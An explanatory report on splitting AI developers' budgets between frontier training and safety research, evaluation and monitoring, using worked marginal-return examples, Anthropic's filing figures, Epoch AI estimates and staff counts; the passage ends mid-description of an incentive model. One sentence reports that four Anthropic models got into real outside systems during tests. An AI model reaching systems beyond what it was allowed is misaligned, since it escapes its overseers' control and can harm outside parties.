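# Dividing AI budgets between frontier training and safety, evaluation and monitoring

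## The budget choice and the economics behind it

Organisations that build or fund advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to divide a limited budget between making AI systems more capable and keeping them safe. The budget includes money, staff time and computing power, or compute, which is measured in chip-hours or dollars. The division matters most for frontier models, the systems at or near the highest current level of general capability, because they take the most compute to build and more capable models can also do more damage. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, make this choice each time they plan what to train next. Governments and philanthropic funders make a related choice when they decide which research to fund.

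### Four uses of the same chips

A developer's resources go mainly to these uses:

- Capability research covers the experiments, data work and training meant to make models more capable.
- Serving customers means inference, that is, running a finished model so that it answers questions, writes code or does other paid work. The company's own staff use inference too.
- Safety research is work meant to make models less likely to cause serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because of how the models themselves behave.
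- Evaluation and monitoring are forms of checking. Evaluation is testing a model to learn what it can do and how it behaves, usually before a decision to train it further or release it. Monitoring is watching its use and its actions once it is at work, inside or outside the company.

Evaluation and monitoring are useful in a different way from safety research, which changes the model itself. A test changes what somebody decides to do with the model, so a test whose result could not alter any decision is worth very little, however clever it is. Economists call this kind of worth the value of information, meaning how much better a decision should turn out because someone ran the test first.

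All four uses draw on the same hardware. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) points out that a unit of compute used for safety research neither serves a customer nor advances the frontier. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic also reports in its IPO filing that customers want more compute than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

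Money, compute and staff are not interchangeable in the short run. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the newsletter writer thezvi, and it was still short of chips. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it cannot turn cash into compute in the same quarter. Staff are no easier to convert, and they need compute too. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Leading AI companies* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI programs that write and run code) has recently been doubling roughly every month. A company that hires ten safety researchers but gives them no chips will probably get less than ten researchers' worth of safety work. The resource to economise on is therefore often compute for a developer, but may simply be money for a charitable foundation.

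People usually express the budget split as a safety share, the fraction of some total that goes to safety research. Writers should always state the total, because the share depends on it. Gan's reference case gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Safety research therefore gets 5 percent of all compute but about 9 percent of research compute, and a company could truthfully advertise either figure.

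### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of the best alternative given up, which can differ a great deal from the price on the invoice. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage that thezvi quotes, counted around $450 billion of cloud agreements that Anthropic must pay for over the next seven to ten years, most of them impossible to cancel. Once a company has signed such a contract, moving a chip-hour from customers to safety research adds nothing to the bill, but the company gives up whatever a waiting customer would have paid for that hour. If the chip would otherwise have been idle, the company gives up almost nothing, and the safety team should use it.

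The same reasoning applies in the other direction, though people use it that way less often. An hour spent on a larger model also has an opportunity cost, which is the safety work or testing that the hour could have supported. So neither use of the budget should be treated as the default, and both need to be justified.

A planner needs to compare the marginal return of each use, meaning what the next unit of spending adds. This can differ greatly from the average return, which is total results divided by total spending so far. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Those figures are averages over every use of compute, including research that brings in no revenue this year. Moving another dollar of compute to serving customers might earn much more than $2.08, since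 customers are queueing, or less, if the best-paying ones already have what they want.

### A worked example

Suppose an organisation has 100 units to divide between training and safety. Training is worth 60 times the square root of the units it gets, and safety is worth 20 times the square root of its units. The square roots represent diminishing returns. Researchers try the most promising ideas first, so later units add less. Gan makes a similar assumption about capability research, under which halving its compute slows progress to about 71 percent of the original pace. Both are modelling choices, and nobody has measured how the value of safety work changes with its budget in anything like this form.

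If x units go to training and y units go to safety, with x + y = 100, the total value is 60√x + 20√y. The marginal return is the slope of each curve, which is 30/√x for training and 10/√y for safety. If one slope is higher, the organisation gains by moving units to that use, so the best split is where the slopes are equal. Setting 30/√x = 10/√y gives √x = 3√y, so x is nine times y, and the best split is 90 units for training and 10 for safety.

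| Units in training | Units in safety | Marginal return, training | Marginal return, safety | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 617.0 |
| 95 | 5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 629.5 |
| 90 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 632.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 626.1 |
| 70 | 30 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 611.5 |

With 95 percent of the budget in training and 5 percent in safety, the next unit of spending is worth about 3.1 in training and 4.5 in safety, so safety is underfunded even though training produces far more value overall. Training's larger total value doesn't show that it should get the next dollar. Nor does a small share show that safety is neglected, since at a 90/10 split it isn't.

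The best split depends heavily on the coefficients. If the safety coefficient is 40 instead of 20, the best safety share rises from 10 units to about 31. In general, the best safety share is b²/(a² + b²), where a is the training coefficient and b is the safety coefficient, so a safety coefficient of 10 gives under 3 units and one of 60 gives 50. Two people could plausibly disagree by a factor of two about how productive safety work is, and their preferred safety budgets would then differ by a factor of about three.

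The total is fairly flat near its peak. An organisation that splits its budget 95 and 5 loses less than half a percent of the achievable total, while one that stays at 90 and 10 when the true coefficient is 40 loses about 3.5 percent. In this model at least, it is therefore more useful to find out whether the coefficient is nearer 10 or nearer 40 than to argue over the last percentage point of the safety share.

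With square-root curves the average return is always twice the marginal return, so a planner who compared averages here would happen to get the right answer. With a different safety curve, comparing averages can give the wrong one. Suppose a safety team's first unit produced a simple fix worth 80, and each unit since has added 1. After ten units the team has produced 89, or 8.9 per unit, which is above training's average of 6.3. But its next unit would add only 1, against about 3.2 in training, so the organisation should cut the team's budget. A team that has spent years building tools with little to show for it might be in the opposite position, with a low average return and a high marginal one.

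A project's cost alone is also a poor guide to whether to fund it. Suppose an organisation starts with 90 units in training and 10 in safety. It should turn down a safety project that costs half a unit and is worth 1, because that half unit would add about 1.6 if spent on training. But it should fund a project that costs ten units and is worth 40, even if all ten come from training, because the cut would lose only about 33.

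### What the example takes for granted

The example measures training and safety in a common unit of value, which real budgets lack. A better model brings its developer revenue, while much of the benefit of safety research is a lower chance of harm to people who never dealt with the company. Economists separate the private return, what spending earns the organisation that pays, from the social return, what it is worth to everyone affected. A company that counts only its private return might sincerely put the safety coefficient at 10, while a government looking at the same research puts it at 40. They would then want safety shares of roughly 3 and 31 percent, respectively, even if they agreed on all the technical facts.

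It also assumes the planner knows the curves. A real planner sees only one point on each, current spending and its results so far, and has to guess the slope.

It also leaves out spillover, where safety work makes models more capable or capability work makes them safer. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability and that outsiders have trouble telling the two apart. If spillover added a quarter to the value of safety work, the coefficient would rise from 20 to 25 and the best share from 10 to about 15. People disagree about whether to add it, because someone who thinks capability is already moving too fast would subtract it.

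The example also simplifies by adding the value of training to the value of safety, as if the two were independent. A serious enough accident would destroy much of what training had produced. Where that risk is large, safety spending also protects the value of the rest of the budget, and total value may depend more on the split than it does in the table.

### The sums involved

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is close to $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. Anthropic's own accounts, as listed by Tom's Hardware, show similar growth, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, a ratio of 3.8.

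OpenAI is larger and has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, reported in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The electrical power of its computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that its computing capacity grew even faster, about 17-fold over those two years, presumably because newer chips do more work with the same power.

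These are running expenses, mostly rent to cloud companies. Much of this data comes from Epoch AI's *AI companies* database, which excludes the up-front cost of building data centres, about $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt site. The database relies partly on press reports, and Epoch warns against treating any single entry as completely reliable. That caution applies to the individual dollar figures, but the growth rates look more reliable to me.

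When compute spending grows this fast, a safety budget set as a fixed share of it grows just as fast. One percent of Anthropic's compute spending at the latest rate is about $400 million a year, nearly as much as the company spent on all its compute in 2023. If the budget is instead a fixed dollar amount, its share shrinks quickly. For example, $100 million that makes up 1 percent of compute spending this year makes up a quarter of a percent next year if the total quadruples.

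### Fixed costs and costs that rise with use

Some of these expenses are fixed, meaning the organisation pays them once, however much people use the result. For example, a developer pays for a training run once, whether the model has one customer or a million. The fixed cost of a new model is also larger than the cost of its final training run, because most R&D compute spending goes to other work, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Designing a new safety test is also a fixed cost, but running it on each new model costs something every time.

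Other costs rise with use, and inference is the largest of them. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference compute between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship, against $6 billion of revenue. Monitoring costs also rise with use because there are more exchanges to check. If a system that checks every exchange cost 5 percent as much as the inference it checks (an invented figure), it would have cost $200 million over those months, or $400 million if usage had doubled. The cost of designing a test would have stayed the same. If an organisation pays for both monitoring and research out of a fixed safety budget, monitoring will leave less money for research as usage grows.

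The equal-slopes rule also doesn't apply neatly when training has fixed costs, because a fraction of a training run doesn't produce the same fraction of a model. Suppose training in the example comes only in blocks of 20 units. The organisation can no longer choose 90 and 10, so it has to compare whole plans. A split of 80 and 20, worth about 626, beats 100 and 0, worth 600. The organisation has to make this comparison before the run starts. Afterwards the cost is sunk, and it can only decide whether and how to use the finished model.

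To apply this to a real budget, a planner has to replace the invented numbers. The planner first needs the organisation's present spending, because the marginal return depends on it. The next step is to estimate what another frontier model earns its developer, what a reduction in catastrophic risk is worth, and how much an extra dollar reduces that risk. Evaluation and monitoring need a separate calculation. The planner can then choose whether to cut service to customers or capability research, and look at how governments and philanthropic funders divide their money. Finally, the planner sets a commitment that someone outside the organisation can check.

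## Counting what companies now spend on safety

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, as Epoch AI notes, so estimates of the present split rely on partial figures. One developer has published a safety share for one week of research and reports its chip spending in its accounts. A business intelligence firm has counted safety staff from public profiles. The safety shares range from about 3 to 12 percent, in large part because they count different things and divide by different totals.

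### One week of compute at Anthropic

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development went to safety work. The post proposes that frontier developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute, and it gives Anthropic's own numbers.

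Anthropic's safety share depends on how it classifies mixed work. The Reuters journalist Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and calls its figures conservative for that reason. Suppose another 4 percent of research compute went to such work. Counting half of it as safety would raise the share from 6 percent to 8, and counting all of it would raise the share to 10. But the rule covers only evenly balanced work. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety, and a company that included ordinary quality improvements could report a high share while following the same rule.

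A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety takes 6 of every 100 research chip-hours and one large training run takes 40. If the run ends and its chips go to customers, safety's share rises to 10 percent, although the safety team has gained no chips. Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly, which would smooth out such jumps. It also plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor them, but for now the 6 percent figure is self-reported.

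Anthropic warns that compute is an imperfect measure of safety work because some safety research relies more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For example, a team that reads transcripts by hand may use very few chips.

Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, and the press disagrees about what it means. Soni reports that safety's share rose to 12 percent for research that AI carried out. Business Today and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* report the same. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of all research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work. Bloomberg journalist Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to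 12 percent of computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research.

Soni's reading is probably right. Two other outlets share it, and Ghaffary's range fits it except for the word "monitoring". EconoTimes is the only outlet with its reading, and it published more than five weeks after the post. Still, news outlets often repeat one another's reporting, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and the 12 percent is too uncertain to base a budget on.

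If Soni is right, the two figures together mean that AI-driven work used at most about half of the research compute. Twelve percent of half the compute is 6 percent of the total, so AI-driven work could have used that much only if the rest contained no safety work. If it used a quarter of the compute, about 4 percent of the rest went to safety. Anthropic's separate estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of its research and development can't tell us AI-driven work's actual share of compute, because it draws on work records such as Slack messages and measures tasks, not chip-hours. One possible reason for the gap between 6 and 12 percent is that people still launch the largest training runs, which are nearly all capability work.

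Ghaffary's wording also leaves unclear whether a safety share includes monitoring, which can use a lot of compute. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors, though Heath notes that this isn't 20 percent of all internal inference. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and it screens each of their actions before it takes effect. A company might count this monitoring as safety, as infrastructure or as part of the cost of running agents. In the last two cases, a safety share of research compute will leave it out.

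### What the accounts add

Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission ahead of its initial public offering. The filing describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, here the responsible development of advanced AI. It reportedly gives no total for safety spending. Tom's Hardware lists the company's three main costs as cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. Spending on safety researchers and the chips they use presumably falls under research and development, along with spending on capability staff.

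The accounts do, however, show roughly how much compute went to paying customers. Gan concludes from them that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending lay elsewhere, and the figures that Tom's Hardware takes from the filing reproduce this result in two steps:

1. Cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026. Total spending on compute and infrastructure was $8.95 billion.
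2. Dividing the first by the second gives 27 percent. The remaining 73 percent, about $6.57 billion, went to other things.

The 27 percent is a maximum for paying customers' share, because cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute. Gan puts this maximum at 27 to 38 percent. The 38 percent figure leaves at least 62 percent for everything else. It appears to cover all of 2025, since it lies between the 44 percent that Tom's Hardware calculates for the first half of 2025 and the 27 percent for the first half of 2026.

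The 73 percent includes several things that aren't research. Anthropic gives some people free access to Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates cost at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, or about 7 percent of the compute bill. Subtracting that leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent. The remainder still includes employees' everyday use of Claude for tasks such as drafting sales emails. It also combines training, experiments and safety research without separating them. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

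The change over time doesn't show how much went to safety either. In the first half of 2025, training, research and internal use took at least $1.20 billion, about 51 percent of compute spending. A year later, that amount was nearly five times as large. The accounts would look the same whether safety took a growing share of the increase or almost none of it.

Accounts are also kept in dollars, which may be split differently from chip-hours. Anthropic says the short-term compute it buys when demand exceeds its capacity typically costs more per unit. If it used that compute mainly to serve customers, serving them would make up a larger share of its compute spending than of its chip-hours.

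Combining the accounts with the July estimate gives a rough dollar figure. Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $360 million for the half-year, or 4 percent of the compute bill. This assumes that a week in July was typical of the previous six months and that all of the remainder went to research. The true figure is lower if staff used a lot of compute for other work, and higher if cost of revenue included large expenses besides compute. Even so, Gan's reference case, with 5 percent of all compute going to safety, seems somewhat high.

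Epoch AI's wider comparison, which covers Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, also has no category for safety. It divides spending into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs. For Anthropic, the breakdown relies on press reports from before the filing and can't separate out staff costs.

### Counting people

Staff counts can include some safety work that compute figures miss. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, identified 373 people working full time on making AI systems safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column published in Mint in 2026. They made up at most about 3.4 percent of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

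Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It defined that work broadly, from aligning AI tools with human values to keeping them secure and protecting users' mental health. It included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. The last two groups don't fit well in a count of full-time workers, and including them raises the total. But the search missed anyone whose public profile doesn't mention safety.

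OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low. Anthropic said its figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety is part of the work of all its key teams. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI didn't reply.

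The objection is reasonable, since an engineer who spends half the week making a model harder to misuse may not have "safety" in their job title. But all three companies declined to give a better number, although each could presumably produce one. If Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true count would be 746, or about 7 percent of employees. For safety staff to make up a fifth of the workforce, Glass.ai would have to have missed about five out of every six.

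The choice of total affects the percentage about as much as the missing people do. The 11,000 employees include sales staff, lawyers and recruiters. If half of all employees worked in research and engineering (an invented fraction), the same 373 people would be nearly 7 percent of technical staff. The percentage can also be misleading if the two counts come from different dates. thezvi reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026. Dividing 119 by that number gives 2.2 percent, but the column doesn't give the date of Glass.ai's count, when Anthropic may have had a different number of employees.

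Headcount is also a poor measure of results. According to the column, a core team of about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its work on protein folding, which led to a Nobel Prize. Headcount doesn't show how much compute each person has, either.

Published papers are easier to count than people, but they're a worse guide to budgets. A company has commercial reasons to keep its best capability research secret, but it has less to lose by publishing safety research, which may also improve its reputation. Suppose a company produces 20 safety results and 80 capability results in a year. If it publishes all of the safety results and 30 of the capability results, safety makes up 40 percent of its papers but only 20 percent of its research output. Paper counts can also understate safety work, because testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards may never lead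 to a paper. The cost of a paper also varies, from a researcher and a laptop to millions of dollars' worth of chips.

### Why a training run is the wrong total

People often use "the cost of building a model" to mean the cost of the final training run, which produces the released version. A safety budget looks larger beside that figure than beside all the compute a company uses for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 9.6 percent, went to the final runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, basic research and other development work.

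Suppose a company with OpenAI's 2024 budget spent $50 million on compute for safety. That would equal 10 percent of what it spent training its released models, but 1 percent of what it spent on all research compute. If it spent 6 percent of research compute on safety, the share Anthropic says it spent in July 2026, that would be $300 million, or 60 percent of the cost of training its released models. A claim that a safety budget is a large fraction of "training costs" therefore depends on which costs the writer means.

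Epoch found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Both companies are far smaller than OpenAI. Over the twelve months Epoch examined, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million.

Epoch had the total from the listing documents but had to estimate the cost of the final runs. It divided the number of arithmetic operations each run needed by the number a chip performs in an hour to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price. The chips have a peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, but Epoch assumed that the main phase of training reaches only 15 to 35 percent of that. It also assumed that a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour to rent.

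For example, a run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million if chips run at 25 percent of peak speed and cost $2 an hour. At 35 percent and $1.50 it costs $12 million, and at 15 percent and $3 it costs $56 million. So the estimate can vary more than fourfold with those assumptions, even when the size of the run is known exactly.

For some models, Epoch had to estimate the size as well. Hailuo 02, a video model, accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated final-run spending, and Epoch estimates its cost at between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's figure from 22.6 to 12.2 percent. Epoch considers 12.2 percent too low, because the calculation removes the cost of training the Hailuo models but not the cost of the experiments done to develop them.

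These errors are too small to overturn the main finding for OpenAI. Its final runs would have to have cost more than five times Epoch's estimate to account for half of its research compute. The exact figure of 10 percent is less certain, especially for later years, because it comes from one company in 2024.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Result | Denominator | Date | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
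| Safety compute, Anthropic | About 6% | Compute used for AI research and development | 13–20 July 2026 | Covers one week and is self-reported; counts evenly mixed work as capability; misses work that relies on people |
| Safety compute in AI-driven research, as Soni reads it | About 12% | Compute used for AI-driven research and development | 13–20 July 2026 | Press accounts disagree on its meaning |
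| Compute outside paying customers, Gan | At least 62%, then at least 73% | All of Anthropic's compute spending | 2025, then first half of 2026 | Overstates research because it includes free access and internal use; says nothing about safety |
| Safety staff, Glass.ai in Mint | 373 people, at most 3.4% | All employees at four companies | 2026 | Misses people whose profiles don't mention safety; includes some temporary and outside workers |
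| Final training runs, Epoch AI | 9.6% | OpenAI's research and development compute spending | 2024 | Depends on estimated costs; makes a safety budget look about ten times larger if used as the total |

### What an insider should count

Someone inside a company can replace most of these estimates with records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the GPU-hours each job uses (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for one hour), along with details such as the type of work, the user and the model. In their sample disclosure, capability research takes 66 percent of compute. The figure is invented, but it happens to match the minimum that Tom's Hardware calculates for training, research and internal use at Anthropic.

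Suppose such a log shows the following use of 1,000 chip-hours:

- 300 for paying customers
- 50 for free access
- 50 for everyday use by staff
- 500 for capability research
- 35 for safety research
- 35 for research that serves safety and capability equally
- 30 for monitoring

The company could truthfully report that safety gets 3.5 percent of all compute or 6 percent of research compute. Counting half of the mixed research as safety would raise the share of research compute to 9 percent, and counting all of it would raise the share to 12 percent. If the company also added monitoring to both safety and the total, the share would be nearly 17 percent. An insider should therefore record the mixed work and the monitoring as separate entries, so that anyone can recalculate the share using a different definition. The log should also cover at least a quarter of a year, because a large training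 run can distort the figures for a single week.

For each mixed project, the insider can also ask how many chip-hours the company would save if it dropped the safety goal and kept the capability goal. Suppose a training run takes 10,000 chip-hours, and 400 of those exist only because the company wants the model to refuse dangerous requests. The opportunity cost of safety is the 400 chip-hours the company would get back, even if a manager could describe the whole run as safety work.

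Staff time needs the same treatment. A short quarterly survey of team leaders could give a usable estimate of the hours engineers spend on each project, which can't be worked out from job titles. The insider can then compare staff with compute, which an outsider can't do. If safety researchers make up 10 percent of research staff but use 3 percent of research compute, they may be short of chips, or their work may need fewer of them.

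Compute requests can help tell those two explanations apart. Outsiders can at best see what a company spent, while insiders can also see which jobs safety teams asked to run and had to delay or abandon for lack of compute. The same records exist for capability teams. Teams may inflate their requests if they know someone is counting, so insiders should look at what the rejected jobs were for as well as how many there were. If the best job waiting in the safety queue looks more valuable than the least valuable job the capability team is running, that is evidence that the next chip-hour should go to safety.

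## What another frontier model earns its developer, and what safety earns it

Job queues can help an insider decide where the next chip-hour should go, but only after someone has put a value on the jobs. A company usually starts with the money that another frontier model would earn and that safety work would earn or save.

### Diminishing returns in loss, rising returns in revenue

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that relate a model's error to the resources used to train it. The usual measure of error is loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text it hasn't seen. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or about 0.966, a cut of 3.4 percent. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

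Each doubling brings the same 3.4 percent cut but costs twice as much as the one before. Doubling a $100 million run costs an extra $100 million, while doubling a $1 billion run costs an extra $1 billion. These returns diminish faster than those on the square-root curves in the opening example.

But customers pay for finished work, not lower loss, and small gains in reliability compound over a long task. On a 50-step job, a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes without a mistake 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, that rises to 61 percent. A customer who needs better than even odds of a flawless job would pay only for the better model.

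Because training is a fixed cost, a given improvement is worth more to a company with more revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express (2026), and thezvi puts the third quarter alone at $16.8 billion. An improvement that raised revenue by 1 percent was therefore worth about $6 million a quarter in early 2025 and $168 million by the third quarter of 2026. A company can sensibly keep paying more for each technical gain as long as its revenue grows faster than that price.

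Being first can also be profitable, and *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons. Early users generate data that improves the model, and a lab can use a better model to speed up its own research. Customers who have built their work around one system also find it expensive to switch.

Anthropic says in its registration statement that it must release more capable models to attract customers and grow revenue, The Indian Express reports. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, so many of them can quickly cut their spending when a rival has a better model.

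The third quarter may be an example. Revenue grew 45 percent, down from nearly 150 percent the quarter before (implied revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second). thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to models that were weaker than those of OpenAI and others, but also mentions data-retention issues with one model and claims of a seasonal dip. One quarter with several possible explanations can't show how much revenue a release adds, so the 10 percent in the examples below is an assumption.

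### A new model as an investment

A company can judge a new model as it would a factory, by its net present value. This is the profit the model will bring in, with later profit counted for less, minus the cost of building it:

NPV = −C + P₁/(1 + r) + P₂/(1 + r)² + …

Here C is the cost, P₁ and P₂ are the profits in the first and second quarters after release, and r is the discount rate, the return the company could earn on its money elsewhere.

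Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and adds 10 percent to quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion. Anthropic's cost of revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 15 percent of revenue, so suppose the company keeps 85 percent of the added revenue, or $1.43 billion a quarter. If the advantage lasts four quarters and the discount rate r is 3 percent a quarter, the profits are worth $5.3 billion today and the net present value is $2.3 billion. If a rival catches up after two quarters, the profits are worth $2.7 billion and the company loses about $0.3 billion. The length of the model's lead can therefore matter as much as its quality.

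Uncertainty about how long the advantage will last can make it worth waiting. Suppose it is equally likely to last one quarter or four. Building now has an expected net present value of about $0.35 billion. If the company could wait a quarter, learn which case it faced and build only in the four-quarter case, the expected value would be $1.12 billion. The difference of about $0.77 billion is the option value of waiting, which comes from being able to drop a bad project before paying for it.

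If rivals keep advancing while the company waits, it may lose some of its four good quarters. If it loses one, the plan to wait is still worth about $0.50 billion and beats building now. If it loses two, the model is no longer profitable even in the good case, and the company should build now or not at all. The same calculation applies when the company is waiting to learn whether a model is safe.

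### The price of a six-week delay

Suppose the company has finished the model and holds it back for six weeks of extra safety work. It loses 10 percent of revenue for 6 of the quarter's 13 weeks:

0.10 × $16.8 billion × 6/13 ≈ $0.8 billion

After serving costs, that is about $0.66 billion in profit. Only the quarterly revenue is a reported figure.

This assumes the money is gone for good, as it would be if a rival's next release ended the model's advantage on the same date despite the delay. If the year of extra sales instead started and ended six weeks later, the company would lose only the return on the money in the meantime, about $70 million. But if customers worth 2 percent of revenue left during the wait and stayed away for a year, the delay would cost another $1.3 billion in revenue. The cost of a delay depends mostly on what rivals and customers do during it. The company can also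 reduce the loss by serving other customers with the chips it had set aside for the new model.

Even the $0.66 billion is nearly twice the rough estimate of $360 million for Anthropic's safety compute over half a year. When a release is waiting on safety tests, the delay can cost more than the chips. Finishing the tests three weeks early would save about $330 million in this example, so giving the testers many more chips might save the company money overall, if a shortage of chips is slowing them down.

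Delays happen before training as well as before release. Anthropic put off the initial training of a new model by more than a month in 2026 to improve its protection against theft.

The cost of delay must be weighed against the losses that safety testing could prevent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts ordinary research, where safety testing at worst loses the developer some time, money and reputation, with a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. In such a race, testing helps determine whether the finished system is valuable or ruinous. A delay that costs $0.66 billion breaks even if it removes a 10 percent chance of a $6.6 billion loss, or a 1 percent chance of a $66 billion loss. Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends on whose losses the company counts.

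### What safety earns the company, and what it doesn't

A company keeps some of the benefits of safety work. Business customers may pay more for a model that is less likely to embarrass them, and a company whose models cause less harm faces fewer legal claims. Fewer incidents also mean fewer interruptions. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after four of its models got into real outside systems during tests.

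Good safety work can also protect a developer's ability to release models. The US Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a formal demand for information in October 2026, partly about the safety and security of its products. The scrutiny could force Anthropic to change how it develops or tests models, or to delay launches.

Other safety measures cost revenue directly. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33.1 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Blocking these customers sooner would cost at most that much, and probably less, since other customers are waiting for the capacity and some of the violations may have been commercial and harmless to the public.

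A developer benefits financially from preventing harm to outsiders only if the law or its reputation would make it pay for that harm. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using a chatbot may never have been the developer's customer, and may be unable to prove which model the fraudster used. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, and avoiding a catastrophe can be worth far more to society than any developer's assets.

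It might seem that a company will release at the right time only if it pays for all the harm it causes. Choi and colleagues show that this isn't quite right, because a company doesn't receive all the benefit of its product either. For a company without rivals, they find that private and social incentives match when two ratios are equal:

(harm the company doesn't pay for) / (harm it pays for) = (benefit to consumers) / (profit)

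For example, suppose an unsafe model does 100 of harm and the company pays for 20 of it, so the first ratio is 4. A safe model earns the company 10 in profit and gives consumers another 40, so the other ratio is also 4. The company then receives a fifth of the benefits and pays for a fifth of the harm. If the model has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, the expected value of release is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 for the company and 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5 for society, so both gain from release. If consumers gain only 10, the expected value for society falls to −16, but it is still 1 for the company, which would therefore release the model.

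### When business customers pay for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which safety does earn money. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The model sometimes makes mistakes, for example by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Tsoy considers everyday harms of this kind and leaves out catastrophic risk. The companies make their decisions in this order:

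1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. Each business bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each business decides how much additional safety training to pay for.
4. The businesses decide how much to sell.

In the basic version, only the businesses bear the losses from accidents, through damaged reputation or penalties. The provider has a reason to care about safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

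Tsoy sets a business's cost per unit sold at a + b/N^β, where N is the total amount of safety training behind the model, a is the cost with perfect training, b is the penalty for imperfect training, and β sets how quickly more training shrinks that penalty. N equals k + n^ρ, where k is the business's own safety data and n is the provider's. ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data fits the business's task less well.

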